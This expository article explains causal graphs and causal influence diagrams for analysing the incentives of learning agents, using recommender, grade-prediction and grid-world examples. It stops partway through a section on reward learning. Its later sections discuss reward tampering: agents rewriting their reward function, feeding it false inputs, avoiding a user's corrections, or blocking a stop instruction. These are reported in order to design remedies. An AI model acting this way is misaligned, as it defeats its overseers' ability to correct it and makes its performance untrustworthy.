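# Causal incentives and causal inference in the alignment of learning agents

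## What do causal models add to the description of a learning agent?

A causal model is a mathematical description of which parts of a system influence which others. Epidemiologists and economists use such models to separate the effects of a drug or a tax from mere correlations. Since about 2019, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have used them to describe learning agents, which are systems that choose actions and are trained towards some objective. Their models build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Many of their questions are about incentives, meaning which things the agent would benefit from knowing, reacting to or changing, given its training objective.

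An ordinary statistical description of an agent records what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and how often. This description holds for the conditions in which the records were collected. It is not enough to predict what will happen when a designer changes something, such as replacing the system or hiding one of its inputs, and these are the cases that matter for safety. In their introduction to a series of essays on the causal foundations of safe AI, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues add that the field already uses causal vocabulary. People want agents that influence the world in good ways and respond properly to instructions, and influence and response are both causal relations.

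### Graphs, functions and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) say that X causes Y if changing X from outside would also change Y, and causes it directly if this remains true with every other variable in the graph held fixed. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence, whereas its absence rules one out (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*).

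A structural causal model fills in the quantities. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: the variables inside the model, the background influences outside it, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background influences. Each inside variable V takes the value

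v = f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into V) and u for the background influences that bear on it. All the randomness sits in u. Once u has a value, the functions fix everything else, and averaging over u gives the probability of every combination of values. Authors differ on one point here. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, assume that the background influences are independent of one another, while the two works by Bareinboim and coauthors let two variables share one, which they draw as a dashed arrow with two heads. The second convention is the handier one when something unrecorded affects two variables at once.

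An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into X. A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this differs from observing that X equals x. Two people roll a die each, and a third records the sum and the difference. Someone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is zero, since both dice must show a one. But if the recorder writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six.

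### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph also implies that some variables in passive data carry no information about others, sometimes once we take a third variable into account. The rule for finding these cases is called d-separation. It works on paths, which are routes along the arrows in either direction, and every step in a path fits one of three patterns.

In a chain, X → W → Y, X carries information about Y, but not among cases with the same W. If a post affects a user's opinion and only the opinion affects later clicks, then among users with the same opinion, knowing the post doesn't help predict the clicks. In a fork, X ← W → Y, X and Y are associated because W influences both, and the association again vanishes among cases with the same W. In a collider, X → W ← Y, X and Y start out unrelated but become associated among cases with the same W. Two dice are independent,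 for example, but once we know they add up to seven, we can work out either die from the other. Looking at a consequence of W can have the same effect.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable and all its descendants are outside Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

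Observational data cannot always distinguish a chain from a fork, because both imply the same independence. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, lists four graphs on three variables: the chain A → B → C, its reversal A ← B ← C, the fork A ← B → C, and the collider A → B ← C. The only independence that the first three imply is between A and C given B. Observational data could therefore distinguish the collider from the other three, but no amount of it could distinguish those three from one another, although they disagree about whether changing A affects C. Dawid concludes that an arrow does not have causal meaning merely by being in a graph, and he warns against drawing causal claims from a graph that summarises independences. He proposes including interventions in the graph, using an extra node that records whether A arose naturally or somebody set it. With that node, the chain from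 A to C implies that setting A can change B and C, while the reversed chain and the fork imply that it cannot.

### Seeing and doing in a recommender's log

Suppose that half the users of a platform are politically engaged. An old recommender system showed political posts to 90% of the engaged users and to 10% of the rest. Engaged users click 60% of the time and the others 20%, whatever the post. For a thousand users the log then looks like this:

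| Users | Saw a political post | Clicked | Saw another post | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 engaged | 450 | 270 | 50 | 30 |
| 500 not engaged | 50 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

If the platform showed everyone a political post, 40% would click (300 of the engaged users and 100 of the others). The rate would be the same if it showed everyone some other post, even though political posts appear to attract more than twice as many clicks. In symbols, P(click | political) is 56% and P(click | do(political)) is 40%.

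Engagement is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. The graph has a fork, post ← engagement → click, which stays open as long as the analyst ignores engagement. Within either row of the table, the two kinds of post do equally well. To correct for the confounding, the analyst can take the click rate for each kind of user and average the rates using each kind's share of the whole population, which gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for either kind of post. This calculation requires a log that records engagement. It also requires knowing, from the graph, that the old recommender responded to engagement and that nothing else influenced both the choice of post and the click. With both, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Without a record of engagement,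 the click rates of 56% and 24% would be compatible with many different effects.

A recommender trained to pick whatever had the higher logged click rate would show everyone politics without gaining any clicks. Worse, logged data can make the inferior option look better, as in a medical example from the 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues. An agent watches physicians choose between two treatments for patients whose ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients given treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and those given treatment 1 recover if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. The agent sees nobody recover on treatment 0 and 37.5% recover on treatment 1. If given to everybody, though, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 only 30%. More records of the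 same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Why each level needs more than the one below

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The first, association, covers what we can infer from seeing something. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if we did something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in the same case if some variable had been different. The 56% belongs to the first level and the 40% to the second. A third-level question is whether a particular user, who saw a political post and clicked on it, would have clicked on a different post if shown that one instead.

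In the second essay of the series on causal foundations, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues answer a counterfactual question in three steps. A sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Someone finds the sprinkler running and the grass green, and asks whether the grass would be green if the sprinkler had stayed off. The first step is to update beliefs about the background from what happened. The sprinkler was on, so it was not raining. The second step is to intervene to switch the sprinkler off. The third is to compute the result with the background unchanged. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass would not have been green.

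The answer came easily because the example supplied exact functions, which the click rates do not supply for the user who clicked. One structural model might give each user a mood that decides whether she clicks on anything during that visit, in which case she would certainly have clicked on the other post. A second might draw her reaction to each post independently. Since 270 of the 280 clicks on political posts came from engaged users, the answer would then be 270/280 × 60% + 10/280 × 20%, or about 59%. A third could make users who click on political posts as unlikely to click on other posts as the click rates permit, which lowers the answer to 32%. All three models reproduce the log, and all three predict 40% in any experiment. Nobody can show the same user two different posts at the same moment, so her two possible reactions are never observed together. As Dawid explains, data can usually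 only confine the answer to an interval in such cases.

Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves that, for almost all structural causal models with finitely many values and no cycles, facts at one level don't determine the facts at the level above. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. There are no exceptions between the first and second levels. Two models of a treatment illustrate the gap between the second and third levels. In one, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it saves half of all patients and kills the other half, who would have lived without it. In both models, half the patients survive whether or not they are treated, so no randomised trial could tell the models apart. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies that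 the patient would have died anyway, and the second that the treatment caused the death.

Learning the effects of interventions requires either an experiment or a causal graph with the right variables recorded. Answering counterfactual questions generally requires assumptions about the functions that relate the variables. The theorem implies that a larger log of observations can't supply this extra knowledge. Counterfactuals are hard to avoid in alignment, because harm, intention and fairness all involve comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

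### Decisions and utilities

The graphs so far contain only variables and no agent. A causal influence diagram adds two kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, stand for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for what its training maximises. All other nodes are ordinary variables, drawn with rounded corners. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node show what the agent observes before it chooses. Hammond and colleagues add an agent, Mr Jones, to the garden example. The sprinkler is his decision, the rain is his observation and the greenness of the grass is his utility.

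A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which gives the agent's decision for each observation, possibly with some randomness. Inserting a policy turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal model, from which one can compute the expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Mr Jones's policy is optimal if he runs the sprinkler whenever it is dry, regardless of what he does in the rain.

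Replacing one policy with another is an intervention on the decision. The recommender's log misleads because it was collected under one policy and the developer wants to know about another, which is a question at the second level. In this example, every policy has the same expected click rate of 40%, so all of them are optimal. Everitt and colleagues use a richer example, in which posts also change users' opinions and the changed opinions affect clicks. There the choice of policy matters, and the diagram has a path from decision to utility through users' opinions.

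Before influence diagrams were used to describe learning agents, they were developed in decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by setting out their options, uncertainties and values. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, defined the value of a piece of information in 1966, and published the paper "Influence diagrams" with James Matheson in 1984. Shachter, who developed many of the algorithms, describes the diagrams as a means of communicating with decision-makers and of finding their optimal policies. A short retrospective, *Influence diagrams* (2005), attributes their mild early influence on automated reasoning to a lack of formal underpinning. The arrows did not need to be causal, because a client who wants to know the best option only needs the diagram to give the right probabilities for each policy.

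Dawid combined influence diagrams with structural causal models in 2002. In his functional influence diagram, ordinary variables and utilities have functions, as in a structural causal model, but a decision has none until the agent chooses one. Everitt and colleagues formalized this and required every arrow to reflect the causal structure of the environment. An older standard required this only downstream of the decision, and they show by example why that is too weak. Two diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy and both meet the older standard, even though one omits an arrow from a variable X to the utility. Only the diagram with the arrow shows that an agent could benefit from controlling X.

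A decision analyst draws an influence diagram for a client, puts the client's values in the utility node, and recommends a policy. An alignment researcher draws one for a machine learning system, puts the training objective in the utility node whether or not anybody would endorse it, and tries to predict what policy training will produce. This prediction assumes that the graph is right and that training comes close to an optimal policy, which is an idealisation. Everitt and colleagues count the dependence on a correct graph as a weakness of all causal modelling, but a smaller one here than in medicine, because a system's designers decide much of its structure, including what it observes and what its reward depends on. A researcher can draw conclusions from the graph without knowing any probabilities. However, the graph alone does not show how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited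 to causal relations that change over time.

For many tasks, nobody can write down the utility. Developers of language models therefore often use learning from human feedback. They collect human judgements, typically by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and use them to fit a second model, called a reward model, that scores outputs. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In a causal influence diagram, the user's request is the observation, the answer is the decision and the score is the utility. How much the answer helps its reader is a separate variable that training does not maximise directly. The judgements are also passive records, like the click log. If careful writers tend to produce longer answers, and judges reward the care, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

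## How does a causal diagram show what an agent is incentivised to do?

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent observes, what it decides and what its training maximises. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram's arrows are enough to work out which incentives the agent could have, without knowing any probabilities. They consider four kinds. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the agent's decision in some case. It has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, the decision affects expected utility through its influence on the variable.

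Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis, and Everitt and colleagues added response incentives and instrumental control incentives. Safety researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to analyse whether developers can get an AI system to report what it knows.

Each concept has a test on the graph that is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the result is negative, no choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph produces the incentive. Completeness means that if the result is positive, at least one such choice does. No other sound test that uses the graph alone can therefore rule out more cases. A positive result shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it is present depends on the functions.

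The theorems cover agents that make one decision, which is enough for a system that makes a prediction or a recommender that treats every visit separately. A researcher can also treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

### What the agent would gain by knowing

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts the grades of its applicants. The university wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this invented case, the arrows are:

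race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences the quality of their education. Gender has no effect on grades.

The value of information of a variable X is the highest expected utility the agent can reach when it observes X, minus the highest it can reach when it does not. The agent can choose a different policy in each case. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, illustrate this with a coin. An agent gets a utility of 1 for calling a flip correctly and 0 otherwise. It gets 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it has to guess, so the value of seeing the coin is 0.5. The comparison makes sense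 only for variables that the decision does not influence, since an agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making it.

The test for value of information starts by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. If the decision and the other observations then d-separate the variable from every utility that the decision can influence, the variable has no value of information. An observation that meets this condition is called nonrequisite.

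The high school passes the test because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy stays open given the applicant's gender and the predicted grade, so the school can help to predict the grade. Gender fails because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. Conditioning on the predicted grade blocks the path that runs through the prediction to accuracy. The other path is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but conditioning on the high school, which is also an input to the model, blocks it again. Race fails too, because it adds no information about the grade once the school is known.

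The proof of soundness is short. If X is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations, then X doesn't change the probability of any level of utility, whatever the agent decides. So if an optimal policy uses X, we can feed it the same possible value of X in every case, and the resulting policy ignores X but has the same expected utility.

Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can affect utility without affecting which decision is best. For example, if the utility is the sum of D and X, the agent should make D as large as possible regardless of X. Everitt and colleagues found that a published proof from 1999 had overlooked this. They instead construct a case in which the agent needs X. When the open path from X to the utility contains no collider, it is enough to flip a coin at the path's source and have every variable on the path copy the result.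 The agent earns 1 for matching the coin, which it can always do with X but only half the time without it.

If the path contains a collider, the construction uses two coins. The agent learns from the collider only whether the coins agree, which is useless by itself. It learns the value of one coin from X, and combining the two facts gives it the value of the other coin, which it has to match. Paths with more colliders need a longer chain of such comparisons, starting from X.

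### Removing useless observations

The minimal reduction of a diagram is the same diagram without the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision. For the grade predictor, this means deleting the arrow from gender to predicted grade and keeping the one from high school to predicted grade. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining observations, so the agent can do just as well without any of the others.

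The tests for response incentives and value of control both use the minimal reduction. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent could react to. Of these arrows, the reduction keeps only those from information that could give the agent a reason to react.

### What the agent has to respond to

For a response incentive, the policy comes first and the change comes afterwards. A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some state u of the background influences,

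D<sub>x</sub>(u) ≠ D(u)

where D(u) is the decision the policy would normally make and D<sub>x</sub>(u) is the decision it would make in the same case under do(X = x). The agent cannot revise its policy once it learns of the intervention. In an explanatory essay, Everitt, Fox and colleagues return to Mr Jones and his sprinkler. He now waters the lawn according to the weather forecast. His decision responds to the forecast, and also to the weather, because the weather changes the forecast. It does not respond to whether his newspaper has arrived, although he can see that too.

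There can be a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, meaning a path whose arrows all point towards the decision. Without such a path, X cannot influence the decision of an optimal policy that uses only the remaining observations. To prove completeness, meaning that a response incentive is possible whenever the path exists, Everitt and colleagues let X switch on and off the information that reaches the agent. When the switch is on, the agent can see from a signal which of two decisions earns 1 and which earns −1. Setting X to zero blanks the signal, and then no policy can average more than zero. An optimal policy earns 1 with the signal, so its decision must change in at least one case when the signal is blanked.

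In the grade predictor, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains after the reduction, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. Race therefore influences the predictions of an optimal model, even though it is not an input to the model and adding it would not improve the predictions.

A response incentive can also be desirable, because people want an AI system to react to its shutdown button or to a correction. If the graph rules out a response incentive on a correction, then some optimal policy ignores the correction. But a response incentive doesn't ensure that the agent responds well, since an agent that blocks a stop instruction is also responding to it. Everitt and Fox leave for future work the question of when an agent responds appropriately.

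### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute of that person been different. In symbols, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

P(D<sub>a′</sub> = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every possible combination of observations pa and attribute value a, and every alternative value a′. The right-hand side is the chance of decision d for an applicant with those observations and that attribute. The left-hand side is the chance that the same applicant would have received decision d had the attribute been a′.

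Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. One half of the proof is immediate, since an optimal policy that never responds to the attribute makes the same decision when the attribute changes. The other half has to cover policies that choose at random. When the attribute changes, such a policy can make a different decision in an individual case even though the probability of each decision stays the same. But if the policy is optimal and fair, it can be replaced by one that doesn't randomise. The new policy ranks the possible decisions in any fixed order and always takes the first one that the original policy would sometimes take. It is still optimal, and it never responds to the attribute.

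This theorem is more informative than an earlier result by Kusner and colleagues, that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only with respect to attributes upstream of it. Race and gender are both upstream of the predicted grade, so a badly trained model could be unfair with respect to either. But only race can create a response incentive, which would make every optimal policy unfair with respect to race.

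Everitt and colleagues propose hiding the high school from the model. This cuts the only path from race to the prediction, which removes the response incentive. It also makes the predictions less accurate, because the high school has value of information. The model is left with gender, which carries no information about grades in this graph, so it can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

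Hiding the school also gives race value of information, because race can now help the model predict the school and hence the grade. If the university later added an input correlated with race, such as an address, an optimal model could use it to recover some of the information lost by hiding the school. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking for value of information as an early warning of this problem.

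It is debatable whether the original predictor was unfair. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, discusses a model that estimates the risk of car accidents from a person's address and marital status. Race influences where people live, so there can be a response incentive on race. Some critics of counterfactual fairness would accept this because they consider an address a reasonable basis for the estimate. One alternative is to object only to the effects of race that travel along particular arrows.

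Another option, considered in Carey and Langlois's paper, is to call unfairness incentivised only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By that standard, neither the accident model nor the original grade predictor has an incentive to be unfair on grounds of race, since knowing race would not improve the performance of either. A graph can show which incentives are possible under each definition of fairness, but not which definition is right. A 2022 paper by Ashurst and colleagues shows that training can reward unfairness even when the labels are completely fair.

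### What the agent would gain by controlling

A variable X has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing both its policy and the function for X than by choosing its policy alone. The new function may use only the inputs that X already has. This is possible in a graph if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the utility. Without such a path, changing X can affect only observations that an optimal policy can ignore.

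The completeness proof has two cases. If the path avoids the decision, X can normally be zero and every later variable can copy it, so that setting X to 1 raises the utility. If the path goes through the decision, X can be the switch from the proof for response incentives. The switch is normally off, and turning it on gives the agent a useful signal, much as a more accurate forecast would benefit Mr Jones.

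Value of control includes things the agent cannot change. Carey and Langlois's paper gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned at once. To predict what the program will try to do, we also need to know what its moves can influence.

An instrumental control incentive adds this requirement. Everitt and Fox's essay explains the definition by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the copy that works through X would change the expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, there must be an alternative decision d such that, for every optimal policy and given some set of observations pa,

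E[U<sub>X_d</sub> | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here X_d is the value X would have taken under decision d, and U<sub>X_d</sub> is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. In Pearl's terminology, the difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable.

The test is whether the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no directed path from the decision to X, then X_d equals X, and if there is none from X to the utility, the value of X doesn't affect the utility. To show that the test is complete, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision, either 0 or 1. The optimal decision is 1 and gives a utility of 1, but if X takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the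 utility falls to 0. The test doesn't need a minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the only decision can't return to it and so never uses an arrow into a decision.

The four tests give different answers for the grade predictor that sees gender and school:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
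| Race | no | possible | possible | no |
| High school | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Education | possible | no | possible | no |
| Grade | possible | no | possible | no |

The last row shows why value of control and instrumental control incentives need to be distinguished. A model that could set the grades might give everyone the same grade and always predict correctly. But its predictions don't influence the grades in this graph, so it can't improve its accuracy this way. If the university used the predictions to decide who gets extra teaching, the graph would have an arrow from prediction to grade, and the model could improve its accuracy by making its own predictions come true.

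### A recommender with numbers

Suppose that a recommender chooses between a calm post and an inflammatory one, and that its training maximises clicks. The post influences the user's mood, and both the post and the mood influence whether the user clicks. The numbers are invented:

| Post | Users who stay moderate | Their click rate | Users who become angry | Their click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
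| Calm | 80% | 0.3 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Inflammatory | 40% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.7 |

The expected click rates are

calm: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34

inflammatory: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50

so the optimal policy is to show the inflammatory post. The graph has a path post → mood → click, which means that an instrumental control incentive on mood is possible. To see whether there is one, keep the inflammatory post but give users the moods that a calm post would have left them in. Only 20% of them are now angry, and the click rate is

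0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

This calculation assumes that background influences are independent. Whatever makes a particular user prone to anger must not also affect clicks by some other route.

Since 0.30 differs from 0.50, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood. The anger that its posts cause accounts for 0.20 of its click rate, and is the only reason to show the inflammatory post. If neither post could change anybody's mood from what a calm post would leave, the calm post would have a click rate of 0.34 and the inflammatory post 0.30. Value of control gives a different figure because it assumes unlimited power over mood. A recommender that could make every user angry would reach a click rate of 0.70.

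Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar recommender without using numbers. They suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer increases its reward.

An agent may change a variable as a side effect even if it has no instrumental control incentive on it. If angry users also vote differently, the recommender changes votes, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because votes don't influence clicks. Carey and Langlois warn about a related problem with proxies. If two variables tend to move together, an agent with an incentive to control one may behave as if it had an incentive to control the other.

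An instrumental control incentive does not amount to an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two on the grounds that intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

### How much the graph leaves open

The graph of the recommender would be the same if inflammatory posts angered only 22% of users. The click rate of inflammatory posts would then be 0.31, and the optimal policy would be to show calm posts. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on mood, because a calm post's click rate would rise from 0.34 to 0.344 if it angered as many users as an inflammatory post, and the definition requires only that the two numbers differ. The inflammatory post becomes the better choice once it angers more than 28% of users. The graph does not show this threshold, so a designer who wants to know whether the recommender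 will stir up anger needs to measure how users react.

Some measures of the strength of a value-of-information incentive don't depend on one particular set of payoffs. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines this strength as the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the agent's payoff across all possible payoffs, but this requires more than a graph.

A second difficulty is that the same data can fit several graphs with different incentives. A missing arrow can hide an incentive to control something, and Everitt and colleagues show that a reversed arrow can hide a response incentive. Suppose an operator's instruction and the signal that reaches an agent agree in every record, and the agent acts on the signal. If the instruction produces the signal, changing the instruction changes what the agent does. If somebody fills in the instruction afterwards by looking at the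 signal, changing the instruction has no effect on the agent. The records are identical in both cases, so a designer can tell whether the agent will obey only by knowing how the records came about.

The designer therefore needs to know the graph. Designers choose the arrows into the decision, and often those into the utility. The university knows what inputs its model receives and how accuracy is scored. But the conclusions about race and gender also depend on facts about society. If gender did influence grades, perhaps through the choice of subjects, it would become a useful observation, and there could be a response incentive on it.

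When in doubt, it is safer to include an arrow between two variables in the environment. Every model that fits the smaller graph also fits the larger one, so the extra arrow can make new incentives possible but cannot rule any out. But a graph with too many arrows rules out few incentives. An extra arrow into the decision needs more care, because giving the agent one observation can make another useless. In the grade predictor, for example, the arrow from high school to the decision removes race's value of information.

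The results also describe optimal policies, and real systems may fall short of them. In their essay, Everitt and Fox mention limited computation and the choice of learning algorithm among the other influences on behaviour. A recommender that never tried inflammatory posts in training could not discover that they increase its reward. A system can also end up pursuing a goal other than its training objective.

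Even perfect training wouldn't settle whether the model uses gender, because there can be more than one optimal policy. The lack of a response incentive on gender guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores gender. If two predictions are equally good for an applicant, another optimal policy could use gender to choose between them. Without the incentive, training doesn't push the model towards unfairness, but the university would still have to check whether the trained model uses gender.

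### Agents that make several decisions

Many systems act repeatedly, and each action can change what they see later. One way to apply the tests is to assume that every decision but one follows a fixed policy. But if the agent gained an observation or lost some control, it would often do better by changing its other decisions too. Treating the whole policy as a single decision avoids this problem, but we can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

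With several agents, both approaches may fail. Everitt and Fox's essay gives the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the score, and the critic's is how well the score predicts the reward. The action influences the state of the world, which influences the reward, but the score does not depend directly on that state. By the single-agent test, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state, but it behaves as if it had one because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states.

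*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the first complete test for value of information when a single agent makes several decisions. The theorem applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it used for the earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition, and so do some agents that forget some of these.

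The test deletes useless arrows into decisions one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's request and writes a note, then later sees both the request and the note when it answers the customer. The customer cares only about the answer. The note adds no information to the request, so the arrow from note to answer can be deleted. The note then has no influence on anything the customer cares about, so the assistant gains nothing from reading the request before writing it, and the arrow from request to note can be deleted too. The order of deletions doesn't affect the final graph. An observation of the environment can have value for a decision if and only if its arrow remains. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound, and van Merwijk and colleagues later proved it complete.

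The proof for one decision doesn't extend to several, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its later decision matches a coin that it could see at the earlier decision. Seeing the coin is valuable if the agent has to use the earlier decision to pass the result on, but the agent can ignore the coin at that point if it has another way to learn the result before the later decision.

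Van Merwijk and colleagues close this loophole by adding a quiz. The environment generates a string of random bits, and the earlier decision determines which bit the agent will see at the later one. At the later decision, the agent must name a position in the string and the bit there, and it earns a point if it is right. The agent can be sure of only the bit it saw, so its answer reveals the earlier decision. The utility adds a second point if that decision matched the coin. An agent that sees the coin at the earlier decision can earn both points every time, while one that doesn't will average less than two. For longer sequences of decisions, the proof arranges many such quizzes in a tree.

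Van Merwijk and colleagues apply this to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a person at every step. All the arrows from suggestions to actions survive the deletions, so each suggestion can have value of information. This supports an earlier claim by Milli and colleagues that such a system can learn about its reward from human orders, but it doesn't settle whether the system has an incentive to follow them. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave to future work the study of response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives in settings with several decisions.

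Their theorem also excludes the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Normally an agent doesn't need to remember them, because it can plan them in advance. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) show that an agent that forgets important observations may need to. In their example, the agent sees a coin when it makes its first decision but not when it makes its second, and it earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If it can see its first decision when making the second, it can use the first to record how the coin landed and always succeed. Otherwise it succeeds half the time. Lee and Bareinboim proposed a test in 2020 that also covers forgetful agents. Carey, Lee and Evans prove that one of its conditions is necessary, but leave open whether the whole test is complete.

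## How can training be redesigned to remove an unwanted incentive?

An instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, so designers can remove the incentive by cutting the path. They can put the variable out of the agent's reach, for example by encrypting the program that computes the agent's reward. Or they can change the training objective so that the agent no longer gains by influencing the variable, even if it still could. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues concentrate on the second approach in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most physical defences.

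### Tampering with the reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly and training maximises the sum of its rewards. A reward function, usually a computer program, reads some information about the world and outputs the reward. An agent tampers with its reward if it inappropriately influences this process instead of doing its task. It might change the program, or the human feedback that updates the program. It might also feed the program false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a faulty GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering, by going to a useless state for which a badly designed reward function gives a high reward.

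When the agent can change the function, there are two paths from its first action to its next reward:

wanted: action → state of the world → reward

unwanted: action → reward function → reward

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes the user's square. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects everything.

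One remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed for agents that can rewrite their own code, is for the agent to judge the future by its current reward function. At step k it maximises

Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) instead of Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>)

where S<sub>t</sub> is the state at a later step t, Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function in force at that step, and Θ<sub>k</sub> is the one in force now. The agent cannot influence Θ<sub>k</sub>, which is already settled when it acts, so it has nothing to gain from making the function more generous.

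It may still have a reason to protect the function. Its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force, which leaves the path

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by the current function

An agent that takes this path into account avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Designers can cut the path by making the agent plan as though its current function would govern all its later actions. The agent then has no incentive to change the function or to preserve it. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so its function is soon correct and it collects diamonds.

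The drawback is that such an agent doesn't prepare for corrections or protect its reward function from accidents. The result also assumes that two arrows are missing from the causal diagram. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes.

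### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

An agent can plan for corrections without resisting them if its actions don't change what it should expect to learn about its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs with this property. In the first, the agent maximises the reward the user intends, which is fixed but hidden, and treats the user's words and actions as evidence about it. This evidence can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy.

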